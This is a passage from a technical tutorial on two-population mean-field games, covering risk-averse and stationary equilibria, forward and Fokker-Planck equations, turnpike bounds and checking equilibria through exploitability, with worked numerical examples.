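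and the consistency condition stays the same. With ε = 0 we are back at the ordinary condition. With ε = 1 the agent prepares for anything that population 2 could physically do. The flow that actually arises is still z, so she has optimised against a flow that need not occur.

This changes what a best response looks like. Suppose there are two places, A and B, an agent's reward is the share of population 2 at her own place, and all of population 2 is forecast to be at A. The ordinary best response is to go to A, for a reward of 1. If up to a tenth of population 2 may be at B, going to A still guarantees 0.9. But if all of it may be at B, going to A guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin guarantees an expected 0.5. Randomising is then strictly better than any deterministic policy, whereas against fixed flows some deterministic policy is always optimal. The Bellman equation for a single flow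 is also no longer enough, because the worst flow depends on the whole policy.

Jeloka and colleagues prove that a risk-averse equilibrium exists for every ε from 0 to 1. They assume finitely many states, actions and time steps, rewards that change at a bounded rate as the distributions change, and transitions that do not depend on the distributions. They describe a policy by the shares of agents in each state who take each action. For each fixed ẑ_2, the expected reward is linear in these shares, so its minimum over all ẑ_2 is concave. They also show that the set W_1 varies continuously with the forecast. The equilibrium then follows from a standard fixed-point theorem.

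For the experiments, they computed ordinary and risk-averse equilibria in four games with ε = 1. They then disturbed the other populations' flows many times, and measured how far the agent's expected reward fell on average in the worst tenth of cases. In all four games it fell less under the risk-averse policy, which they read as robustness. But a smaller fall can also come from a lower starting point. Subtracting the fall from the undisturbed reward shows what the agent actually received in those bad cases:

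| Game | Undisturbed, ordinary | Undisturbed, risk-averse | Worst tenth, ordinary | Worst tenth, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 7.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Chasing, 3 populations | 12.13 | 12.05 | 10.97 | 10.95 |
| Chasing, 4 populations | 11.91 | 11.78 | 10.65 | 10.65 |
| Stock trading | 136.65 | 130.56 | 111.44 | 108.47 |

By this measure, the risk-averse policy did better only in grid navigation, and it did worse in stock trading even in the bad cases. The comparison is imperfect because each policy faced disturbances around its own equilibrium, and the policies are designed for the single worst flow rather than the average of the worst tenth. Still, the figures give little reason to expect the risk-averse policy to serve an agent better when the forecast fails.

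In grid navigation, guarding against risk can greatly reduce reward. Two populations move on a grid of 25 cells. Population 2 heads for one corner, and an agent of population 1 receives a reward equal to the share of population 2 in her cell, as in the example of A and B. The ordinary policy follows population 2 along a nearly fixed route. The risk-averse policy spreads population 1 over many cells and loses 95 per cent of the undisturbed reward.

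Part of the loss comes from choosing ε = 1. W_1 then includes every route open to population 2, even though its reward depends only on how many of its members reach the corner, so it has no reason to go anywhere else. A smaller ε would exclude the most far-fetched routes, but W_1 would then depend on the forecast, which makes the worst case much harder to compute. Jeloka and colleagues tested values below 1 only in a game with three locations.

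## What does consistency require of the two distributions?

A driver who expects an empty motorway is right to take it, so she satisfies the optimality condition even if every other driver expects the same and the motorway fills up. The consistency condition rules out such forecasts by requiring each population's distribution flow to be the one that arises when all its members follow their policy.

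### The forward equation as a head count

Suppose that population 1 has N_1 agents and that N_1 z_{1,t}(x) of them are in state x at time t. About a fraction π^1_t(a | x) of these take action a, and about a fraction P^1(x′ | x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}) of those who take it move to x′. The number who go from x to x′ by way of a is therefore about

N_1 z_{1,t}(x) π^1_t(a | x) P^1(x′ | x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}).

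Every agent who is in x′ at time t + 1 came from one state by one action, so adding up over x and a counts each of them once. Dividing by N_1 turns the count into a share:

z_{1,t+1}(x′) = Σ_x Σ_a z_{1,t}(x) π^1_t(a | x) P^1(x′ | x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}).

The word "about" drops out as N_1 grows, because independent shocks average out. The same count for population 2 uses N_2, π^2 and P^2.

The computer-security example can illustrate one step numerically if defenders and attackers affect each other's transitions. A maintained computer stays secure. A neglected one becomes vulnerable with probability equal to the share of active attackers. A vulnerable computer becomes secure if its owner repairs it. An idle attacker who searches for a target becomes active with probability equal to the share of vulnerable computers, and an active attacker becomes idle if she stops. At time t, 20 per cent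 of the computers are vulnerable and 40 per cent of the attackers are active.

| State | Share at t | Policy | Probability of leaving the state | Share that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.8 | maintain 0.75, neglect 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Vulnerable | 0.2 | repair 0.5, wait 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Idle | 0.6 | search 0.5, rest 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Active | 0.4 | continue 0.8, stop 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

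At time t + 1, the share of vulnerable computers is 0.2 + 0.08 − 0.10 = 0.18, and the share of active attackers is 0.4 + 0.06 − 0.08 = 0.38. After a second step, the shares are about 0.168 and 0.360.

These policies need not be best responses. Given the initial distributions, any pair of policies produces exactly one pair of flows, so consistency alone does not exclude any behaviour.

### Two-way, one-way and no coupling

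In this example we have to compute the defenders' and attackers' flows together, one step at a time, because the defenders' 0.168 at the second step depends on the attackers' 0.38 at the first, which depends on the defenders' 0.2 at the start. Changing one population's policy also changes the other's distribution, even if the other's policy stays the same. If all defenders maintained and repaired their computers from the start, no computer would be vulnerable after one step. Searching attackers would then find no targets, and the share of active attackers after two steps would be 0.304 instead of 0.360.

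Influence may also run in only one direction. If an idle attacker who searched found a target with a fixed probability of 0.2, however many computers were vulnerable, z_1 would disappear from the attackers' equation. For given policies, we could then solve that equation first and use the result in the defenders' equation. We still might not be able to solve the game one population at a time, because the attackers' best policy depends on z_1 if their reward does.

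When neither transition rule depends on the distributions, each population's flow follows from its own policy and initial distribution. The defender's transition rule in the previous section was of this kind, since a neglected computer always became vulnerable and the attackers affected only the loss ℓ that a vulnerable computer caused. Whatever the attackers do, every computer is secure one step after all defenders maintain and repair, and vulnerable one step after they do neither.

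The two populations are still linked through the optimality condition. Maintaining and repairing was the best policy when many active attackers made ℓ equal to 1, and doing neither was best when ℓ was 0.04. The attackers can therefore move every computer from one state to the other through their effect on π^1, even though z_2 does not appear in the defenders' forward equation.

Guo and Laurière give one-population examples of both extremes. In their model of crowd motion, the distribution affects only the reward, and a pedestrian's next position depends on the step she chooses and on random noise. In their epidemic model, the distribution affects only the transitions. A susceptible person who socialises becomes infected with probability w μ(I), where μ(I) is the infected share and w is a constant. The reward includes a cost of social distancing and a cost of being infected.

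With two age groups, we could replace this probability by w_{j1} z_1(I) + w_{j2} z_2(I) for a member of group j. If w_{12} and w_{21} are both positive, we must run the two groups' equations together. If w_{12} = 0, group 2 does not infect group 1, and we can run group 1's equation first.

### The continuous-time form

Bensoussan and colleagues let the members of each population i move with a drift g_i while random disturbances of strength σ_i push them about. Over a short time τ, an agent's position changes by g_i τ on average, with a standard deviation of about σ_i √τ. The density m_i(x, t) of population i then satisfies a Fokker-Planck equation. In one dimension and with a constant σ_i, it is

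∂m_i/∂t = (σ_i²/2) ∂²m_i/∂x² − ∂(g_i m_i)/∂x, for i = 1, 2.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the density at x changes. The first term on the right comes from the random disturbances, which spread agents out, so the density falls at a peak and rises in a trough. The second comes from the drift, which carries a share g_i m_i of the population past x per unit of time. If more agents leave the neighbourhood of x on one side than enter it on the other, the density there falls.

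The equation is the same head count on a very fine grid. Suppose that in each step of length τ an agent moves up by h = σ√τ with probability ½ + gτ/(2h), and otherwise moves down by h. This gives her the right average movement and, nearly, the right variance. The agents at x after the step came from x − h or x + h, so

m(x, t+τ) = ½[m(x−h) + m(x+h)] + (τ/2h)[g(x−h) m(x−h) − g(x+h) m(x+h)],

where the densities on the right are those at time t. If we subtract m(x, t), divide by τ and let τ shrink to zero, the first bracket becomes the spreading term and the second becomes the drift term.

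The two Fokker-Planck equations are coupled if g_1 depends on m_2 or g_2 on m_1, for example because a dense crowd slows everyone down. In the crowd model of the previous section, agents choose their velocity freely, so the drift is the chosen velocity, and each equation contains only its own density once the velocities are fixed. The best velocity for a selfish agent in population 1 is −∂u_1/∂x, which points in the direction that lowers her expected cost u_1. The density m_2 still affects population 1's movement because it affects u_1.

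Bensoussan and colleagues introduce the Fokker-Planck equations in a problem where a planner sets every agent's rules. The equations describe only where agents go under given rules, so they do not depend on who chose the rules or why.

### Matching the distribution of actions

If rewards or transitions depend on other agents' actions as well as their states, the forecast of actions must also match what agents actually do. This is the extra condition of Ghosh and Aggarwal. In the table, the attackers' states and policy imply that 30 per cent search, 30 per cent rest, 32 per cent continue and 8 per cent stop. The next period's action distribution depends on that period's states, so we update the states first and then compute the actions.

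Guo and Laurière instead require the joint distribution of states and actions, z_t(x) π_t(a | x), to match. The joint distribution contains more information than the separate distributions of states and actions. Suppose that half of the attackers are armed and half strike. If the armed ones strike, half of the attackers do damage, and if the unarmed ones strike, none do. The separate distributions are the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on them is also the same. A match in the joint distribution also guarantees a match in the states, since summing over actions gives the share in each state.

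### When a shock hits everybody

The head count relies on shocks hitting agents independently. Suppose instead that, with probability 0.4, a flaw in software that all defenders use becomes public. If it does, every neglected computer becomes vulnerable at once, and if it doesn't, none does. Each neglected computer still becomes vulnerable with probability 0.4. But the share of vulnerable computers in the next period is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.3 if the flaw becomes public and 0.1 if it doesn't. The earlier figure of 0.18 is now only the expected share, and the actual share never equals it.

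Consistency must therefore hold separately for each outcome of the shock. If c_t is the shared shock at time t, the forward equation becomes

z_{j,t+1}(x′) = Σ_x Σ_a z_{j,t}(x) π^j_t(a | x) P^j(x′ | x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}, c_t).

Each sequence of shocks now has its own pair of flows, and policies may depend on the shocks so far. An agent has to forecast both distributions after every possible sequence.

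Li, Liang and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Field Game of Relative Performance Portfolio for Two Populations*, study investors who care about how their wealth compares with that of others. An investor in population i with final wealth X maximises the expected value of −(1/δ) exp(−δ(X − H_i)), where δ measures her risk aversion and H_i is her benchmark:

H_i = λ_{i1} E[X_1 | shared shocks] + λ_{i2} E[X_2 | shared shocks].

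The two expectations are the average final wealth in each population, given the shared shocks, and the weights λ measure how much she minds each population's success. Consistency requires the averages in the benchmark to equal those that the optimal portfolios produce. The full distributions of wealth don't matter, because investors' rewards depend on other investors' wealth only through these averages.

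Conditioning on the shock changes an investor's best portfolio. Suppose that the others' average wealth will be 110 if the market rises and 90 if it falls, with equal probability, and that she compares herself only with this average, with weight one. She can match the average in both cases by taking on the same market exposure as the others. If we wrongly used the overall average of 100 as her benchmark, the same portfolio would seem to leave her 10 ahead or 10 behind, and she would seem to want less exposure.

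In Li and colleagues' model, a continuously varying market disturbance affects both populations. The assets of population 2 also jump together at random times, whereas jumps in population 1 hit each investor independently. They look for an equilibrium with constant portfolios, which reduces consistency to three equations in three unknowns. The unknowns are each population's average exposure to the shared disturbance and population 2's average exposure to the shared jumps.

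When population 2's assets jump, the benchmark of an investor in population 1 jumps too. None of her assets moves with these jumps, so they affect her best portfolio only indirectly, by changing how much of the shared disturbance population 2 takes on.

### When agents leave after a match

*Optimal Matching Strategies in Two-sided Markets* (Bayraktar, Chu and colleagues, 2026) models a market whose members stop searching once they find a partner. For example, population A could be job seekers and population B firms with one vacancy each. Every agent has a fixed quality, meets members of the other population at random times, and chooses a threshold, the lowest quality it will accept in a partner. Two agents match if they meet while both are unmatched and each one's quality is at least the other's threshold.

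Let f_A(x, t) be the density of unmatched job seekers of quality x, f_B(y, t) that of unmatched firms of quality y, and u_A and u_B the thresholds. Then

∂f_A(x, t)/∂t = −λ_B f_A(x, t) ∫ f_B(y, t) dy,

where the integral covers all firms with y ≥ u_A(x, t) and u_B(y, t) ≤ x. The rate λ_B is how often a job seeker meets a firm. The integral is the probability that this firm is unmatched, good enough for her and willing to hire her. The equation has no inflow because quality never changes and nobody joins the market late.

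f_A counts only unmatched job seekers, so its total starts at one and falls over time as they match. An agent's full state consists of her quality and whether she is matched, and each population's distribution over full states always sums to one.

Rescaling f_A and f_B so that each sums to one again would be wrong, because in this model a job seeker may still meet a firm that has already filled its vacancy, and the meeting then fails. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two populations are equally large, each agent meets the other side at rate 1, and everybody accepts everybody. The unmatched share F then follows F′ = −F², so F = 1/(1 + t), and half of the agents are still unmatched at t = 1. With rescaled densities, the equation would be F′ = −F, and only 37 per cent would be unmatched by then.

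In the ordinary definition, the other population's policy enters a player's equation only through that population's distribution. Here the job seekers' equation contains the firms' thresholds as well as their distribution, because whether a match forms depends on what the other side accepts. The equilibrium of Bayraktar and colleagues therefore requires each side to expect the thresholds that the other side chooses.

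The relative sizes of the two populations also matter, because a firm fills a vacancy whenever a job seeker finds a job, so equal numbers must leave each side. Bayraktar and colleagues ensure this by setting λ_A/λ_B equal to the ratio of job seekers to firms. With two job seekers per firm, for example, a firm meets job seekers twice as often as a job seeker meets firms, and when half of the firms have filled their vacancies, a quarter of the job seekers have found jobs.

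### Common mistakes

Each population's counts should be divided by its own number of agents, but it is easy to divide by the total number instead, particularly when the counts come from one list. Suppose there are 900 defenders and 100 attackers, and 40 of the attackers are active. The active share is 0.4, but dividing by 1,000 gives 0.04, which makes neglecting a computer look ten times safer than it is. We can detect the mistake by adding up the shares, which come to 0.9 for the defenders and 0.1 for the attackers instead of 1 for each. Checking only that the totals stay constant would miss it, because the forward equation preserves any total. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their finite version of the game by dividing each population's wealth by its own number of investors. The one-population game with fixed labels is an exception, since its shares are meant to be fractions of the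 total.

Another mistake is to update one population with the other's next-period distribution. Suppose a program updates the defenders, overwrites z_1, and only then updates the attackers. It would use 0.18 instead of 0.2 and find 37.4 per cent of the attackers active instead of 38 per cent. If it updated the attackers first, it would get them right but find 17.6 per cent of the computers vulnerable instead of 18 per cent. The shares sum to one either way, but the answer depends on which population is updated first. In a matching market, the numbers of matches on the two sides also stop agreeing. The error disappears when the distributions are constant over time, so a test on such a case will not reveal it. We can avoid it by storing both old distributions until both updates are done. In the forward equations of Ghosh and Aggarwal and of Aydın and Başar, every distribution on the right-hand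 side is from the same period.

Consistency is a condition that the modeller imposes on the forecast. Agents do not aim at it, though readers may think they do, particularly if they meet it under Aydın and Başar's label "optimal". The forward equation involves no maximisation, and no agent gains by making a forecast come true. In the motorway example, no driver is trying to keep the share at 62.5 per cent.

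If we make the mistake of including the forward equation in the driver's own problem, we get a different solution, the planner's share of 31 per cent on the motorway. The procedure is correct for a planner, and Bensoussan and colleagues use it to minimise the total cost of both populations with the Fokker-Planck equations as constraints.

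## Must the populations settle down?

Both conditions can hold even if the distributions never stop changing. Many papers study a narrower kind of equilibrium, in which both distributions and both policies stay constant. Aydın and Başar distinguish three versions of the problem, which differ in whether the game has a last step and whether the modeller fixes the starting distributions.

| Version | What the modeller fixes | What we solve for |
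|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | z_{1,0}, z_{2,0} and the number of steps T | Both policies and both distributions at each of the T steps |
| Infinite horizon from a given start | z_{1,0} and z_{2,0} | The same for infinitely many steps |
| Stationary | Neither a start nor an end | One constant policy and one constant distribution per population |

In the stationary version, the starting distributions are part of the solution. A stationary equilibrium is also an infinite-horizon equilibrium, but only if the populations start at z_1 and z_2.

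A stationary equilibrium has far fewer unknowns. If each population has two states, the share in one state determines its distribution, so a stationary equilibrium has two unknown shares, compared with 198 for a game of 100 steps. Ghosh and Aggarwal concentrate on stationary equilibria for this reason, and note that work on changing distributions generally uses a finite horizon. In economics and operations research, the stationary version is often the default. Light and Weintraub, for example, use "mean field equilibrium" without qualification to mean one with a constant distribution.

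### What a last step does

The defender from the section on optimality pays 0.1 to maintain a secure computer and 0.5 to repair a vulnerable one, with γ_1 = 0.9. Suppose a vulnerable computer costs her ℓ = 0.3 per step. If the game never ends, her best policy is always to maintain and repair. If it ends after a fixed number of steps, she stops repairing when three or fewer steps remain, because a repair would then cost more than it saves, and she also stops maintaining at the last step.

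If all defenders do this, the share of vulnerable computers may rise towards the end, which may attract attackers. Defenders who foresee this may change their behaviour earlier. A finite-horizon equilibrium can therefore differ from an infinite-horizon one with the same initial conditions, especially near the end.

### The stationary condition

Ghosh and Aggarwal write φ^j for the map that takes population j's policy and both distributions one step forward, which is the right-hand side of the forward equation. The distributions are constant if

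z_j = φ^j(π^j, z_1, z_2) for j = 1, 2.

An invariant distribution of a Markov chain is a distribution that the chain leaves unchanged. Here z_1 must be an invariant distribution of the chain that describes a member of population 1, but that chain's transition probabilities depend on z_1 and z_2.

The policies in the head count of the previous section show what this means. Secure computers go unmaintained with probability 0.25, owners repair vulnerable ones with probability 0.5, idle attackers search with probability 0.5, and active ones stop with probability 0.2. Let v be the share of vulnerable computers and a the share of active attackers. The shares stay constant if as many agents enter each state as leave it:

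0.25 a (1 − v) = 0.5 v and 0.5 v (1 − a) = 0.2 a.

One solution is v = 1/15 and a = 1/7. Individual computers still change state there. At each step, about 3.3 per cent of all computers become vulnerable and owners repair the same number. If we hold a at 1/7, a secure computer becomes vulnerable with probability 1/28, and the defenders' chain is an ordinary Markov chain with a single invariant distribution, v = 1/15. But we can write down that chain only if we know a, which depends on v.

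The other solution is v = a = 0, since without vulnerable computers no attacker finds a target, and without active attackers no computer becomes vulnerable. The same pair of policies therefore has two pairs of constant distributions. This could not happen if each chain had fixed transition probabilities and every state could be reached from every other. In a stationary equilibrium, each policy must also be a best response to the constant distributions.

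### Populations that never arrive

The equations for v and a have two solutions, but the populations do not reach both. From the earlier start, with 20 per cent of computers vulnerable and 40 per cent of attackers active, the shares fall towards 1/15 and 1/7 rather than zero, and the remaining gap eventually halves about every 20 steps. This matters when economists study a change of policy by comparing a market's stationary equilibria before and after it, because the comparison does not show how long the transition takes or whether it ends at the new equilibrium.

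The populations do not always reach a stationary equilibrium. *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions* (Light, 2026) gives an example with one population, two states and one action. An agent moves to state 1 with probability equal to the share of agents in state 2. If the share in state 1 starts at 0.7, it is 0.3 at the next step, then 0.7 again, and it keeps alternating between the two values. The only stationary share is 0.5, and a population that starts elsewhere never gets closer to it. Light uses the example to show that a common numerical method can fail, but because agents have only one action, the same numbers also describe how the population actually evolves.

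With two populations, a cycle can arise even if each population on its own would settle at once. Suppose that predators and prey move between places A and B. Each predator goes to A with probability equal to the share of prey that were there, and each prey animal goes to A with probability equal to the share of predators that were at B. If 80 per cent of predators and 50 per cent of prey start at A, the shares at A are

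| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Prey | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

and the cycle repeats every four steps. If the prey stopped responding and their share at A stayed the same, the predators' share would be constant after one step. The same is true of the prey if the predators stopped responding. The stationary equilibrium has half of each population at A.

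### Bounds on the gap

Aydın and Başar prove conditions under which such cycles cannot occur, and bound the distance between the three kinds of equilibrium. They assume finitely many states and actions, discounting, and costs and transition probabilities that change at a bounded rate as the distributions change. They also add a regularising term to the costs, which makes each best response unique and smooth, so the bounds apply to the equilibria of the regularised game.

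Let z^T be the flows of a finite-horizon equilibrium with T steps, and z^∞ those of an infinite-horizon equilibrium from the same start. If the populations' influence on themselves and each other is weak enough, there is a number s > 1 such that, for times t well before T,

Σ_j Σ_x |z^T_{j,t}(x) − z^∞_{j,t}(x)| ≤ C / s^{T−t}

for some constant C. Each further step away from the end therefore shrinks the bound by a factor of s. The infinite-horizon equilibrium from that start is then also unique.

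The number s must be smaller than 1/γ, where γ is the larger of the two discount factors. If both are 0.9, s is below 1.11, and the bound takes at least 44 steps to shrink a hundredfold. If one population has a discount factor of 0.99, it takes at least 459 steps, even if the other population is much less patient. The actual gap may shrink faster than the bound. For the defender with a fixed loss of 0.3, the last step affected only the final three decisions.

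The distance between the infinite-horizon equilibrium and the stationary one, z_1 and z_2, requires a stronger condition, under which the usual iteration for computing the stationary equilibrium is eventually a contraction. There is then a number q < 1 such that

Σ_x |z^∞_{j,t}(x) − z_j(x)| ≤ C′ q^t

for each population and every start, with some constant C′. Both populations then settle down, and they do so at a geometric rate.

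The predator-prey example shows that the weaker condition does not guarantee that the populations settle down. The predators and prey have no choices, so we can set their rewards to zero. If both discount factors are below 0.4, the example satisfies the condition for the first bound but not the condition for the second. A long finite game matches the infinite one exactly, because their flows are identical, but neither flow ever settles.

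When the stronger condition holds, both bounds do, and adding them gives the gap between the finite-horizon equilibrium and the stationary one. At time t it is at most a constant times

q^t + 1/s^{T−t}.

With q = 0.9, s = 1.1 and T = 100, this sum is about 1 at the start, 0.35 at step 10, 0.014 at step 50, 0.39 at step 90 and 1 at the end. The populations start from the distributions the modeller chooses, stay near the stationary equilibrium in the middle of the game, and may move away from it near the end.

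### The turnpike

Economists call this pattern a turnpike, after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long journey does well to detour to the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance and leave it near the destination. On a short journey, the detour may not be worthwhile.

Earlier turnpike results for mean-field games mostly assumed either weak interactions or monotonicity, which roughly means that agents dislike crowds. Under either assumption, the stationary equilibrium is unique, and long games approach it from any start. Without such assumptions, there may be several stationary equilibria, or flows that oscillate forever. Ghattassi, Kong and Masmoudi (2026), in *Local Turnpike Stability for Two-Population Second-Order Mean-Field Game Systems*, ask when a two-population game still stays near one particular stationary equilibrium. They extend a one-population result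 by Cirant and De Bernardi.

Their model is the continuous-time crowd model from the section on optimality, except that the space wraps around like a circle and the crowding cost of population i is a more general function f_i(m_1, m_2) of the two densities where the agent is. The agent also incurs a final cost at time T. She does not discount, so in the stationary version she minimises her long-run average cost.

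Let m̄_1 and m̄_2 be the densities of a stationary equilibrium. Ghattassi and colleagues prove that there are positive numbers δ, C and σ, none of which depends on T, with the following property. If the starting densities are within δ of the stationary ones, and the final costs and their slopes are within δ of the stationary costs, then at least one equilibrium satisfies

Σ_i max_x |m_i(x, t) − m̄_i(x)| ≤ C δ (e^{−σt} + e^{−σ(T−t)}).

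This has the same form as the discrete-time bound, but it holds only for populations that start near the stationary equilibrium. It does not rule out other equilibria that have the same starting point but do not approach the stationary one.

### When the turnpike is stable

Random movement evens out any bump in the densities, but if agents are attracted to crowds or avoid each other strongly, their choices can make a bump grow. The main condition requires the smoothing to be stronger than this effect for every joint disturbance of the two populations, which is a stricter requirement than the same condition on each population separately.

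The condition is explicit when both populations are spread evenly and costs are linear, f_i = a_{i1} m_1 + a_{i2} m_2. On a circle of length 1, the weakest smoothing has strength λ = 4π² ≈ 39.5. The condition of Ghattassi and colleagues includes two positive weights, one per population, which we may choose freely. With the most favourable weights, it becomes

a_{11} + λ > 0, a_{22} + λ > 0 and (a_{11} + λ)(a_{22} + λ) > a_{12} a_{21}.

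Suppose that a_{11} = a_{22} = −20, so agents are attracted to their own population and monotonicity fails. Each population passes its own test, since 39.5 − 20 = 19.5 is positive, and the left-hand side of the joint test is about 379. What happens then depends on how the populations affect each other:

- If they avoid each other, with a_{12} = a_{21} = 25, the right-hand side is 625 and the test fails. Where population 1 is slightly denser, population 2 thins out, which attracts more of population 1.
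- If population 2 pursues population 1, which avoids it, then a_{12} = 25 and a_{21} = −25. The right-hand side is −625 and the test succeeds.
- If only one population responds to the other, the right-hand side is zero and the test succeeds however strong the response is.

In the pursuit case, Ghattassi and colleagues show that the populations may oscillate on their way to the stationary equilibrium. These oscillations should be hard to see, because in the linearised equations with equal own-population effects, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of more than 500 over each full cycle whenever the condition holds. The predators and prey above can cycle forever because they follow a fixed rule and nothing smooths out their movements.

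A stationary equilibrium need not be an even mixture. Ghattassi and colleagues also consider two populations on an interval with walls, where agents are mildly attracted to their own population and very strongly avoid the other. In the limit, each population occupies one half of the interval, and they find that this arrangement satisfies their condition. They use an interval because a separated pattern on a circle can be rotated freely, so a small rotation does not die out and the condition generally fails. They prove the theorem only for spaces that wrap around, so applying it to the interval assumes that the proof carries over.

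By symmetry, the arrangement with the two populations on opposite sides is also a stationary equilibrium. If the theorem carries over, each arrangement is a turnpike for populations that start close to it, and the starting distributions determine which one they follow.

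## How do you check a proposed equilibrium?

Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier than finding one. The proposal consists of two policies and two distribution flows, so we don't have to search for anything except each agent's best reply. The check has four steps:

1. Start both populations from their initial distributions, run the two forward equations together under the proposed policies, and compare the resulting flows with the claimed ones. If they differ, consistency fails.
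2. Hold the resulting flows fixed and solve each population's Bellman equation. This gives the highest expected reward that a representative agent could obtain.
3. Compute what the proposed policy earns against the same flows. The Bellman recursion still works if we average over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum.
4. For each population, subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2, and add the two differences.

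Perolat and colleagues describe this check as two recursions, one forward in time and one backward. In a game with a last step, each recursion passes through the game once. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, a pass takes about a billion multiplications per population, which a computer can do easily. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that the distributions can be computed exactly when there are few states and actions, but larger problems usually need an approximation, such as a finite sample of agents, which adds its own error.

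If the game has no last step but the claimed distributions are constant, one application of the forward equations is enough for step 1. If the distributions keep changing forever, we have to stop the check at some step T. If any two rewards in a single step differ by at most D, the steps after T add at most γ^T D/(1 − γ) to an agent's possible gain. With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, that is less than 0.0003 after 100 steps.

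### Exploitability

The sum in step 4 is the exploitability φ(π) from the definition of the equilibrium:

φ(π) = Σ_j [max_{π′} J^j(π′, z^π) − J^j(π^j, z^π)].

As before, J^j is an agent's expected discounted reward, averaged over her starting state, and z^π is the pair of flows that the two policies produce. If we used the claimed flows instead of z^π, a policy that is optimal only against a false forecast would pass the check.

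We can also calculate the gain one action at a time. Take V^j_t(x), the best value in the Bellman equation, and let Q^j_t(x, a) be what an agent can expect if she takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The difference V^j_t(x) − Q^j_t(x, a) is the shortfall of that action. It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Cheng and Jaimungal (2023), in *Risk-averse mean field games*, show that a player's exploitability in a finite game is the sum of her expected shortfalls. The same argument works here. An agent's first action costs her its shortfall and leaves her with the best value from the next step onwards, from which her second action subtracts its own shortfall, and so on. The gain available to population j is therefore

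Σ_t γ_j^t Σ_x Σ_a z^π_{j,t}(x) π^j_t(a | x) [V^j_t(x) − Q^j_t(x, a)].

No term in this sum is negative, so φ(π) is zero exactly when no agent in either population ever takes a suboptimal action. Consistency holds whether or not φ(π) is zero, because z^π is computed from the policies.

States that nobody occupies don't enter the sum. As in the defender example, we can correct a policy there without changing either flow.

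### A game with two places

Suppose that two populations can each be in one of two places, L and R. In each period, an agent collects the payoff of the place she is in and then picks her place for the next period at no cost. The discount factor is 0.9 for everyone. If x is the share of population 1 in L and y the share of population 2 in L, the payoffs are

| | In L | In R |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.4 − x + 0.5y | −(1 − x) + 0.5(1 − y) |
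| Population 2 | −y − 0.5x | −(1 − y) − 0.5(1 − x) |

Members of population 1 dislike being near each other, like being near members of population 2, and get a bonus of 0.4 in L. Members of population 2 dislike being near anyone, but their dislike is twice as strong for their own population as for population 1.

An agent's choice today affects only where she is tomorrow, and she can move again after that. Her best policy is therefore to go wherever the next payoff is higher. If both places will pay the same, any choice is a best response. For both populations to be willing to use both places, the two payoffs in each row must be equal:

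0.4 − x + 0.5y = −(1 − x) + 0.5(1 − y), or 2x − y = 0.9,
−y − 0.5x = −(1 − y) − 0.5(1 − x), or x + 2y = 1.5.

Doubling the first equation and adding the second gives 5x = 3.3, so x = 0.66 and y = 0.42. Population 1 then earns 0.4 − 0.66 + 0.21 = −0.05 per period in L and −0.34 + 0.29 = −0.05 in R. Population 2 earns −0.42 − 0.33 = −0.75 in L and −0.58 − 0.17 = −0.75 in R. Over an infinite future, these payoffs are worth −0.5 and −7.5.

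A different proposal is x = y = 0.5 with everyone staying put. The distributions then stay at 0.5, so consistency holds. Population 2 earns −0.75 in both places, so its members cannot gain by moving. But population 1 earns 0.15 in L and −0.25 in R. A member of population 1 who stays in R forever gets −0.25/0.1 = −2.5. If she moves to L, she gets −0.25 now and 0.15 in every later period, which is worth −0.25 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.1. She gains 3.6, while a member already in L gains nothing. Half of the population is in each place, so the average gain, or exploitability, is 1.8.

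The shortfalls give the same number and also show where the mistake is. The best values for population 1 are 1.5 in L and 1.1 in R. Staying in R for one more period and then acting optimally is worth −0.25 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.74, so its shortfall is 0.36. Half of the population does this in every period, so the average loss is 0.18 per period, or 0.18/0.1 = 1.8 in total after discounting.

We could try to repair the proposal by sending all of population 1 to L. This is optimal against x = y = 0.5, and population 2 still has no reason to move, so both policies are best responses to the claimed distributions. But after one step x is 1, not 0.5, so consistency fails. With x = 1 and y = 0.5, population 1 earns −0.35 in L and could earn 0.25 in R, so each member could gain 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, where 9 = 0.9 + 0.9² + … is the discounted number of periods after the present one. Population 2 now earns −1 in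 L and −0.5 in R, so each member of the half that stays in L could gain 4.5, an average of 2.25 across the population. The repair has raised the exploitability from 1.8 to 7.65, and repeating it would send population 1 back to R.

| Proposed shares | Policies | Shares one step later | Gain, population 1 | Gain, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Everyone stays | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
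| 0.5, 0.5 | Population 1 goes to L, population 2 stays | 1, 0.5 | 5.4 | 2.25 |
| 0.65, 0.42 | Everyone stays | 0.65, 0.42 | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| 0.66, 0.42 | Everyone stays | 0.66, 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

A proposed equilibrium fails the check if it puts a whole population in one place, because the other place would always give that population a higher payoff. Both populations must therefore use both places, and (0.66, 0.42) is the only pair of constant shares at which they are willing to do so.

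### Different policies, same distributions

At (0.66, 0.42), both "always stay" and "redraw" are best responses for everyone and keep the shares constant. Under "redraw", each member of population 1 goes to L with probability 0.66 in every period, and each member of population 2 with probability 0.42, wherever they are now. About 45 per cent of population 1 and 49 per cent of population 2 therefore move in every period, but within each population equal numbers move to and from L.

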